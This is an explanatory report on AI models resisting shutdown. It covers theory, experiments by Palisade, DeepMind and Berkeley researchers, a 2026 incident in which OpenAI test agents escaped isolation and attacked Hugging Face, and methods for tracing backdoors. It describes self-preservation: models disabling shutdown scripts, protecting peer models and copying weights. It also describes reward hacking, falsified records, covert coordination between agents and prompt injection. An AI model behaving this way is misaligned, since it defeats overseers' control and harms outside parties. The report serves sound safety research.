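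## Models that resist being shut down

Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a system could come to resist shutdown without anyone deliberately giving it that aim. Theorists made this argument long before language models were able to resist shutdown. Since 2025, researchers have seen models disable a shutdown script so that they could finish a set of maths problems. These models were ordinary products of AI companies that nobody had tampered with, and the researchers gave them only a task and a warning that the computer was about to shut down.

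### Why almost any goal gives a reason to stay on

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would try to avoid being shut down. He later reduced the argument to an example in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016): a machine whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. Bostrom (2012) called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same few things are useful for nearly any final goal.

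The philosopher David Thorstad breaks the argument into three steps (Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*):

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it preserves itself.
2. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. They are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad mainly objects to the move from step 1 to step 2, because an agent can have several goals. An assistant that aims both to finish a report and to respect its user's wishes has reasons both to stay on and to stop when asked. The argument doesn't show which reason is stronger. Thorstad adds that the argument is weakest where the stakes are highest, since a catastrophe would also defeat many of the goals an agent might have.

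Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made the phrase "a wide range of goals" precise. They studied Markov decision processes, simplified worlds made of states, in which each action leads to another state and each state carries a reward. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. They proved that in worlds with certain symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal to keep options open. Many worlds in which an agent can be shut down have these symmetries.

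A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leaves it in one permanent state, or stay on and settle in any of nine others. If only the long run matters, the best policy is to go to the state with the highest reward. For any assignment of rewards that makes shutdown best, swapping the shutdown state's reward with another state's makes that other state best. There are nine such swaps, so shutdown is best in only one assignment in ten. The agent places no special value on survival in any of these assignments. It usually stays on because doing so gives it nine states to choose from instead of one.

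The theorem is about optimal agents, but a trained network need not be optimal or maximise any reward. Even *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats power-seeking as proven in such settings, repeats a general caution against drawing conclusions about trained systems from optimal ones. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended it further in 2023 by assuming that an agent learns some goal that fits its training, with every such goal equally likely. Goal misgeneralisation arises from the same ambiguity about which goal is learned. Under this assumption, the swapping argument holds again in situations unlike the training.

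Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. If they were, a model trained not to steal goats or garden snakes might well steal an albino snake, because there were none in its training. Real models generalise from what they have learned. They can generalise wrongly, as the CoinRun agent did, but its error was in a consistent direction, and the mathematics can't be used to predict which direction training will favour when the new situation is a shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points to another gap, which is that Turner's team only conjectured that agents which avoid shutdown would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense.

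### What would make an agent accept shutdown

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise. There is a 0.3 probability that it will be shut down before it finishes, but it can block the shutdown by giving up 0.05 of its reward. If it complies, its expected reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If it blocks the shutdown, its reward is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so blocking is better. If the agent also receives 1 for allowing the shutdown, the expected reward for complying rises to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1, and complying is better.

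More generally, let *p* be the probability of shutdown, *c* the cost of blocking it and *s* the reward for allowing it. Blocking is better whenever

*c* < *p* × (1 − *s*).

With the numbers above, *s* has to be more than about 0.83 before the agent complies, so a small bonus for good behaviour would not be enough. But if the bonus is too large, such as a reward of 1.2 for shutdown, the agent would do best to switch itself off and leave the task undone. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this in 2024. Under certain assumptions, including that the agent doesn't object to tampering with its off switch for its own sake, it will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and try to cause shutdown if it prefers the outcome of stopping.

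Thorstad replies that a request to stop can change what an agent prefers. A dog that wants to eat something foul may still drop it when its owner says so. A request is also evidence that continuing could do harm. In the example, once the request arrives, an agent gets nothing for complying and the value of the finished task minus 0.05 for blocking the request. It would stop if it took the request as a sign that the task was now worth less than 0.05, or if it disliked disobedience enough. Both replies assume that the agent cares about harm or about people's wishes, and a developer worried that an agent will resist shutdown can't take that for granted.

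Another proposal is to train agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this with small agents that collected coins on a grid, where pressing a button extended the game. The agents learned to choose between the long and short games at random while collecting coins efficiently in either. Thorstad objects that the agents sometimes give up coins they could have collected, and that the loss grows with the number of coins available in the longer game.

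### Palisade's maths problems

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave 13 models a choice much like the one in the example. The three researchers work at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In each of more than 100,000 trials, a model solved simple maths problems on a computer and ran a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request would trigger a script to shut down the computer. It could allow the shutdown, or disable the script first and finish the problems.

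When the researchers gave no instructions about shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted it in 88 to 95% of trials, according to Thorstad. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when told to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished. Its rate fell to 2% only when the researchers added that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

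Many of the other models resisted shutdown much less. In Palisade's first round of tests, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 never resisted, whether or not they were instructed to allow the shutdown. But Opus 4 had nearly always chosen blackmail when it faced replacement in Anthropic's tests, so a model's behaviour in one shutdown scenario doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another.

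The strangest result is that models were consistently less likely to allow the shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though developers train models to give the system prompt more authority. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that Grok 4 resisted 72% of the time with the instruction in the user's message and 97% of the time with it in the system prompt. Some models said they ignored the user's instruction because the developer's took precedence. This can't be the real reason, because the same models resisted more when the instruction was in the developer's message. Palisade has no explanation for the difference.

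Palisade also tested whether models resist shutdown in order to survive. The researchers told some models that the computer held the only copy of them, and that after a shutdown "you will never run again". Resistance rose substantially in every model given this warning. The researchers interpreted the result cautiously, because the warning was unrealistic and the models may have recognised it as fiction.

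### The same test with clearer instructions

In July 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gave a less dramatic account. The company's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, built a similar environment and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. In this version, an early shutdown would also stop the model from submitting its answers. The team ran each variant 1,000 times.

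| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| The next request will shut the computer down | 7% |
| The same, with an advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after you are wiped | 100% |
| Shut down, now that you have submitted your answers | 100% |

The low figure in the first row overstates the resistance, because the team counted any action except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure. This included trying to submit answers early and looking at the script before complying. Some failures in the second row were more serious, since the model tried to rename the script or remove its permission to run. Whenever Gemini failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish its task or save its work.

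In 89% of the failures that followed the advance instruction, Gemini's reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room where a voice warns a player that picking up the key will end the game early. The player might reasonably assume that the real task is to get the key without ending the game.

The clarified instructions had the same effect on o3 and o4-mini, which complied in all 500 trials of each version. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well when the DeepMind team tried them in its own environment. One likely reason is that DeepMind's prompt also included an instruction to comply by continuing to ask for problems. The team added this after noticing that Gemini sometimes tried to accept shutdown by doing nothing.

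One commenter on DeepMind's post objected that the researchers had answered the wrong question. The commenter argued that the models had worked out that shutdown would interfere with their goal, as instrumental convergence predicts, and that clear instructions overrode this reasoning only because current models give more weight to following instructions. One of the researchers replied that a model that protects a task it has just been given is much less worrying than one that carries its own goal from one conversation to the next. They agreed about most of what had happened in the experiment but disagreed about whether developers can keep such reasoning in check by stating priorities in plain language. The commenter expects this to become harder as companies train models on longer tasks.

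### Survival, task completion or confusion

A survival drive would explain why the warning about never running again increased resistance, and it could explain Grok 4's persistence, but it fits badly with DeepMind's other results. A model that valued its continued operation as an end should resist whether or not it has finished its maths, and should resist most when it learns that someone will wipe it. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini did neither. If these models prefer to survive, the preference is weak enough that one clear sentence can override it.

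Training that rewards task completion explains more. Companies train reasoning models on huge numbers of scored problems, and the models may behave as if they were still being scored. That would explain why they were willing to stop once the task was done, and why the excuses they gave Palisade were mostly about finishing the work. It would also explain some disobedience to clear instructions, if the tendency to finish tasks is stronger than the tendency to obey.

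One reader of Palisade's results tested this idea with a prompt that awarded points for finishing the task but, after a shutdown notice, only for allowing the shutdown, the same change that makes compliance the better choice in the worked example. Adding the line about never running again to this prompt made no appreciable difference. The effect Palisade found with a similar line therefore seems to depend on instructions that leave the choice open. It might reflect a faint preference that matters only when little else does, or the line might lead the model to play a doomed machine from a story. Task completion alone doesn't explain the effect, since shutdown leaves the maths equally unfinished with or without the warning.

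Ambiguous instructions best explain the steady rise in DeepMind's table. They explain Grok 4's 67% poorly, because that instruction said what to do about the unfinished task. In Palisade's tests, OpenAI's coding model codex-mini resisted 47% of the time under a similar instruction. Ambiguity and task completion probably worked together, with training pushing the model to continue the maths when its priorities were unclear. None of the three explanations predicts that an instruction would be less effective in the system prompt.

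*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) supports the emphasis on tasks. The benchmark gave ten models seven office-like jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one job, an agent had to submit its analyses before the company retired the virtual machine it was using, and the shortcut was to interfere with the shutdown controls. In others, the shortcut was to take another team's budget or a better-funded computing account. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

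The experimenters varied one condition at a time. When they blocked the official procedure, leaving only the shortcut to finish the job, models used the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, up from 4 of 210. Describing the job as critical made no difference, and adding existential language made almost none. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it was useless for the task. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Only some of the jobs involved shutdown, so this is indirect evidence about self-preservation, but the models broke rules mainly when doing so was the way to finish the job.

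### Protecting other models

A model can also resist shutdown when it has no task to protect. In spring 2026, Dawn Song of UC Berkeley and colleagues there and at UC Santa Cruz published *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which examined how models act when a different model faces shutdown. The tested model worked at a fictional AI company, where it either graded another model's work or managed the server that held the other model's weights. Files in the environment described the two models' past interactions. If the tested model did its job properly, the other model would be shut down, and the instructions didn't ask it to prevent this.

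All eight models tested sometimes protected another model, at rates of up to 99%. They inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown settings, behaved well only when they thought someone was watching, or copied its weights to another server. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro once changed the date on a weight file so that it would qualify for transfer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly. It refused tasks that would lead to the shutdown, called them unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

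Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown more often when it knew of another model, in 31% of trials compared with 1% when it was alone. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were gone, the other model would "lose its partner".

The calculation about unfinished tasks can't explain this, because saving the other model brings no reward and usually means doing the assigned job badly. Song told Kahn that the team does not know the cause. The paper's possible explanations include role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, safety training that stretches the idea of harm too far, and a real motive to preserve the other model. In *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026), the researchers suggest "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", which matches Haiku's response. *Agentic AI Weekly* (Berkeley RDI, 2026), published by the institute behind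 the study, says that "peer-preservation" is only a label for the behaviour and does not imply genuine intent.

Song's team stresses that its prompts gave the models no incentive to protect anyone. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues still class the study as a stress test built around a peer, and they see such specialised framing as a reason to prefer more ordinary settings. The criticism has some force, because the scenario, like the blackmail one, has the makings of a story. The history of a friendly relationship is a strong hint about what might matter, and the models protected trusted partners much more than uncooperative ones. The models also wrote their reasoning on a scratchpad that the researchers said nobody would monitor.

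However, Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied another model's weights when the team ran the scenarios in software that companies actually use for agents, and Berkeley RDI says that others have replicated the results. The evidence still does not justify the conclusion in *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* that the behaviour is probably inherent in highly capable models. Most of the models that Lynch's team tested, for instance, never used secret sabotage to protect another system. Google DeepMind research published in March 2026 also found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared once prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. Song's results suggest that a relationship in the context can have a similar effect to a goal.

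### Newer models interrupted at ordinary work

The most recent large test, reported in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), used recordings of agents doing programming work instead of invented companies and dramatic threats. The researchers cut each recording off partway through and inserted a request to stop, and the tested model had to respond as if the work were its own. They tested seven models with six kinds of request, such as a direct order, a production emergency or a warning that the budget was nearly used up. With 150 recordings and ten interruption points in each, this came to 63,000 trials.

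A model can have good reason to ignore such a request, because an attacker could have written it. The researchers therefore gave each model a tool for checking whether the trusted operator had signed the message. With this tool, models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The rate was 1.4% in recordings of real developers at work. The researchers also ran smaller tests without the tool, and others in which they planted a false shutdown request in a file the agent was reading, where the correct response was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

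| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

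Fable 5 looked like one of the more resistant models in the tests without a signature check, but its rate of resistance was zero in the tests with one. This suggests that it had mostly distrusted the shutdown message, and the same caution protects an agent from prompt injection. That explanation is somewhat uncertain because in most failures without the check, the models kept working and gave no reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when asked, and an attacker could stop it just as easily.

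In the recordings of real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine, so distrust does not explain every failure. Kimi K3 verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. It treated a budget warning that told it to stop as a reason to hurry. Some failures were probably mistakes, as when a model agreed to stop but selected the option to delay. The researchers did not list survival among the common reasons, though they put 8 to 17% of the failures in a catch-all category.

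Grok 4.6's rates are far below Grok 4's 97%, but the tests are too different to show that xAI has fixed the problem. Palisade's models could edit the shutdown script, while Biyani's could only reply to a request, and the test blocked any further commands. Biyani's test would also have given a perfect score to an agent that talked its operator out of ever making the request. The chance that models recognized the test is a smaller worry than usual, at least for the recordings of real developers, which two judge models found about as realistic as genuine transcripts.

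All the goals in this test also came from the tasks. Biyani and colleagues expect that an agent that acquired a misaligned goal in training might resist more, and they propose running the same test on models with planted goals, such as those in *Sleeper Agents*. DeepMind's researchers also expected stronger resistance if the goal that shutdown would interrupt had come from fine-tuning rather than a prompt.

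## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. As in the shutdown experiments, their goal came from an assigned task, and there is no sign that an outsider had tampered with the models. But these agents acted on real systems, and many of them adopted aims from other agents, not from OpenAI.

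### What happened

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a program and a security flaw in it, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to each other.

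*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They found that on the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in an internal service that other agents also used, and some of them replied. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

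The agents got into Hugging Face with the help of login credentials they found exposed on the internet. On 11 July they began running their own commands on its servers, then copied private code and a limited amount of private data. Most of the runs ended early on 12 July, probably because an outside process stopped them, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, other agents then gained control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. That set off an alert on 19 July, and a day later OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, which Hugging Face had already made public.

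About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never deployed and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

### Four causes

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns that contributed to the agents' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Most of the evidence comes from searching old training and test records after the attack. It shows that these patterns were present beforehand, but not how much each contributed.

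The reward hacking had begun in training. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. OpenAI found that such elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the rewards reinforced it. MacDiarmid's team found that learned cheating can also spread to other kinds of misbehaviour, but the attack was still an attempt to cheat on a test.

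Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Submitting those flags would have earned them a perfect score, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check whether they had used the intended flaw. But some of the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check this, and the agents spent days attacking other companies' systems to get around the expected check.

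OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and its agents rarely gave up. There were 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to end up on the board. But in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra says that a number of agents with solvable tasks also took part.

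Agents had also communicated without authorisation before the attack. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams and send messages through an official tool. On 12 May, during training, an agent without that tool needed a missing file and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others began leaving similar notes. The total amount of such communication stayed fairly flat over the training run that OpenAI examined, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

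OpenAI believes the models generalised from authorised teamwork, and that training then reinforced the habit. The first step would be goal misgeneralisation, since cooperating had always been right when the tool was present. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company has not reported an experiment that tests it, such as training a similar model without teamwork.

In the clearest example of one agent adopting another's goal, an agent preparing to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems wrote in its reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

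One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments, and Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to it. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in. Like the mind viruses that Papadopoulos's team created, the plan spread through text that agents read. But nobody had designed these messages to spread, and most of the agents already had the same goal of getting a passing score on a task they could not do.

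Some agents resisted the pressure. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. When a different agent vetoed the email as social engineering, the agent that had proposed it obeyed. An agent's readiness to defer to others could therefore restrain it as well as push it further.

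For an individual agent, the messages were an outside influence that changed what it pursued, but they came from within OpenAI and were only partly hidden from the company. One of its teams saw message board activity in late May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using an earlier message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise how much the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

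OpenAI's own records show that cheating and serious side communication were increasing well before the attack. The full combination of events may still have been rare, as OpenAI suggests when it attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

### What the agents were trying to achieve

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the transcripts, including the written reasoning, of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system could record several motives for each agent.

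| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

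When limited to one main motive per agent, the system labeled about 60% of the agents as trying to understand or reach the scorer and about 30% as trying to find solutions or records. OpenAI's account places more emphasis on the search for solutions. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because records of earlier attempts could also reveal how the scorer worked. Either way, the agents attacked mostly to get a better score.

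Survival is not on the list, and the agents that gave up their own runs are stronger evidence against it as the main cause. Some experiments on the test system could only help other agents, because the agent running them would probably fail its task or stop running before it saw the result. The agents in charge of these projects recruited volunteers and sometimes pressured them. One agent with a very large budget of remaining work worried about wasting it. Others urged it to go ahead, and it judged the sacrifice "rational" after concluding that its own prospects were probably near zero anyway.

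Another volunteer had promised to take part but asked for a two-hour delay. A coordinator told it that its result would "save hundreds". The volunteer wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It decided to keep its promise.

Many of these agents had already seen a flag that they or others had worked out by cheating, and believed the scorer would fail them for it whatever they did next. They called this being "poisoned". An agent that expects to fail loses little by helping others, so the episodes are weaker evidence of altruism than the word "sacrifice" suggests. They are still evidence against a drive to survive, because the agents agreed to stop, and an agent that valued its own continuation would have had a reason to keep running even after its task was lost.

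One agent, which Dwarkesh Podcast calls the villain of the story, did back out. It had invented one of the riskier experiments and agreed to try a more ambitious version, but cancelled minutes before submitting its answer. It reasoned that the experiment might spoil its score, and submitting the answer ended its run anyway, so it was protecting its task rather than itself.

Some agents preserved their notes, which kept the work going. The one that started the message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, and others saved copies of theirs in case the system reset them. The agents that handed on their work often expected to stop soon. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, one agent decided to wait for access to return, and another posted on the board that the route was closed.

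None of this was a proper test of resistance to shutdown. The agents whose runs ended on 12 July do not seem to have known beforehand that they would end. The investigators also searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, including deceiving humans and helping other agents, but not for self-preservation, so they could have missed a weaker or rarer drive to keep running.

The agents understood they were breaking the rules. Their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, and in the transcripts the investigators checked for this, no agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none of those agents did. At least 96 agents falsified small parts of their own records to test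 a way of deceiving the scorer. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but seldom about hiding from people.

### How far the investigations reach

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could cover, agreed with them on seven questions, and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text. One marked removal concerns how the main model was trained. The investigation also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI's account is the only one available of how training contributed.

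The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. They acknowledge in a footnote that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions.

The amount of material was a more serious problem. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of word fragments long, and could read only selected parts. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest, though it was one of the two models under investigation. The model made errors they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that its analysis was "very credulous", and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

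The count of motives depends on this analysis, which was not checked in detail for lack of time. Its broad result is probably right, since the messages and the agents' actions also show that the agents were preoccupied with the scorer. The smaller figures, such as the 21 agents that wanted to help others, deserve less trust, because a model that treats agents' statements as true could easily exaggerate how much they wanted to help.

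### A warning or a security failure

In *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, Rao describes the two extremes of the argument that followed. Some saw the incident as the start of an autonomous machine civilisation, while others saw it as an ordinary security failure involving badly isolated software.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is close to the second pole. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Khlaaf argues that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. On this view, OpenAI benefits from attributing autonomy or intent to the models "where it doesn't exist", because this excuses the company and makes its products look powerful. The social scientist Hannes Cools made a similar point in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), saying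 that people had chosen to switch off the safeguards and that the AI had followed its instructions.

OpenAI's own findings justify much of this criticism. The company monitors its models' written reasoning in many other settings, but it did not in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that the model's tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Staff had also missed or misjudged warnings since May.

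The claim that the agents were only following instructions has held up less well. Cools made it in July, a month before the investigators reported that the instructions ruled out other methods and that the agents knew it. Before the August reports, the writer Cal Newport also argued in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue* that systems built for ExploitGym are designed to break into servers. This is true of the agents' skills, but it does not explain why hundreds of agents with separate tasks worked together against a company that was not part of the test.

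A second dispute is about how to describe the agents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the incident as the rise and fall of three agent "civilizations", with comrades who gave their lives. The neuroscientist Anil Seth replied, in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". Seth also worried that such stories could lead people to think AI systems are conscious and deserve rights, according to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. The economist Christian Catalini wrote that the model "did not want to escape". He blamed training that rewards high scores, and a race between companies that discourages caution.

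Patel answered that the behaviour makes no sense without words such as intention and motivation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with the essay, told Axios that the agents are not human but that it is extremely hard to describe the incident without such words. Mallen compared earlier cheating to students looking at an answer sheet, and this incident to a whole class secretly trying to break into the teacher's office after school to rewrite their answers.

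Seth's objection is strong against claims that the agents had feelings. An agent that writes "OH MY GOD!" on finding the message board may only be producing text that fits the moment. But having a goal does not require consciousness. These agents kept looking for a passing score as one method after another failed, and some worked to make the whole group more capable. No programmer wrote that behaviour into their code. Catalini's explanation is also compatible with the agents having a goal, because a model would get one through training.

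The security argument and the warning about goals therefore conflict less than their supporters suggest. Better isolation, which OpenAI was responsible for providing, would probably have stopped this attack, but it would not have changed what the models tried to do. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told The Korea Times that the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in a hacking operation, and OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". The agents treated OpenAI's controls as obstacles to a score and showed hardly any interest in the people behind them, so there is little support for the more dramatic reading that they had turned against their makers.

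OpenAI's response covers both problems. It has tightened isolation and now requires monitoring for tests of its more capable models. It is also changing its training to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

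## How to trace where a model's resistance came from

OpenAI could search its own training and test records to find out why its agents attacked Hugging Face. A company that rents a model from another developer has much less evidence. If its agent keeps working after being ordered to stop, the cause could be text in the agent's context, an unclear instruction or something in the weights, and all three can produce the same refusal. The company can separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time and repeating the order.

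### Six tests, from cheapest to most expensive

Investigators should first save a full copy of the context, memory and settings, because clearing them destroys evidence. They also need to repeat every test many times, because one run in which the model complies proves little. Even Grok 4, which resisted shutdown the most in Palisade's experiments, allowed it in a third of trials when told to do so with its task unfinished.

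| Test | Likely cause if the resistance stops | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the context and memory | Injected text, a false memory or another agent's message | Clearing also removes a backdoor's trigger |
| Restore the original system prompt | A careless or unauthorised change to the prompt | The changed prompt may have contained a trigger |
| State that stopping takes priority over the task | Ambiguity, or a habit of finishing tasks | A weak planted goal might also give way |
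| Vary suspected triggers, such as dates and names | A backdoor, if one detail switches the resistance on and off | Nobody can try every possible trigger |
| Run earlier versions of the model | Training that came after the last obedient version | One stage of training changes many things |
| Retrain without the suspect data | The removed data | Removing data also changes the mix of what remains |

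If clearing the context ends the resistance, the investigators can give the saved text to a model from another developer. An injected instruction would probably influence that model too, while a trigger should work only on the model with the backdoor. Neither outcome is certain, because models differ in how easily injections redirect them.

Changing the wording of a prompt can quickly show whether it caused the behavior. Restoring Grok's earlier prompt corrected its behavior, and adding one sentence that gave shutdown priority was enough to make Gemini 2.5 Pro comply. If rewording fails, investigators can repeat a check Google DeepMind used and order the agent to stop after it has handed in its work, to see whether it was protecting its task or itself.

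Testing earlier versions of a model can help show which stage of training caused its resistance. Resistance that is already present after pretraining points to web text, including stories about AI, while resistance that grows during reinforcement learning points to the rewards. But a behavior can appear later than the training that caused it. Hu's team planted a harmful command in pretraining data, and a model could act on it only after later training had taught it to use tools. A customer usually can't compare versions or retrain the model without the developer's help.

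### What one result is worth

A single test rarely proves what caused a model's resistance, but it can change the odds of each explanation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of refusals to stop come from planted behaviour and the rest have ordinary causes, such as an ambiguous instruction. Suppose also that clarifying the instruction ends the refusal in 90% of ordinary cases and 20% of planted ones.

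Out of 1,000 refusals, 50 are planted and 950 are ordinary. After the clarification, the resistance persists in 40 of the planted cases and 95 of the ordinary ones. The probability of planting, given that the resistance persists, is therefore

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%.

Planting is now six times as likely as it was before, but an ordinary cause is still more probable. If the clarification had worked, the probability of planting would have fallen to about 1%.

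The answer depends heavily on how often clarification fails to stop resistance in ordinary cases. If it failed in 67% of them, the rate at which Grok 4 kept resisting, continued resistance would raise the probability of planting only from 5% to about 6%. A second test as informative as the one in the example would raise the probability from 30% to 77%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's, so rewording the same instruction would not count as a second test.

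### Narrowing the search for a trigger

Several tools can suggest which triggers to try. *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner from Microsoft, requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models.

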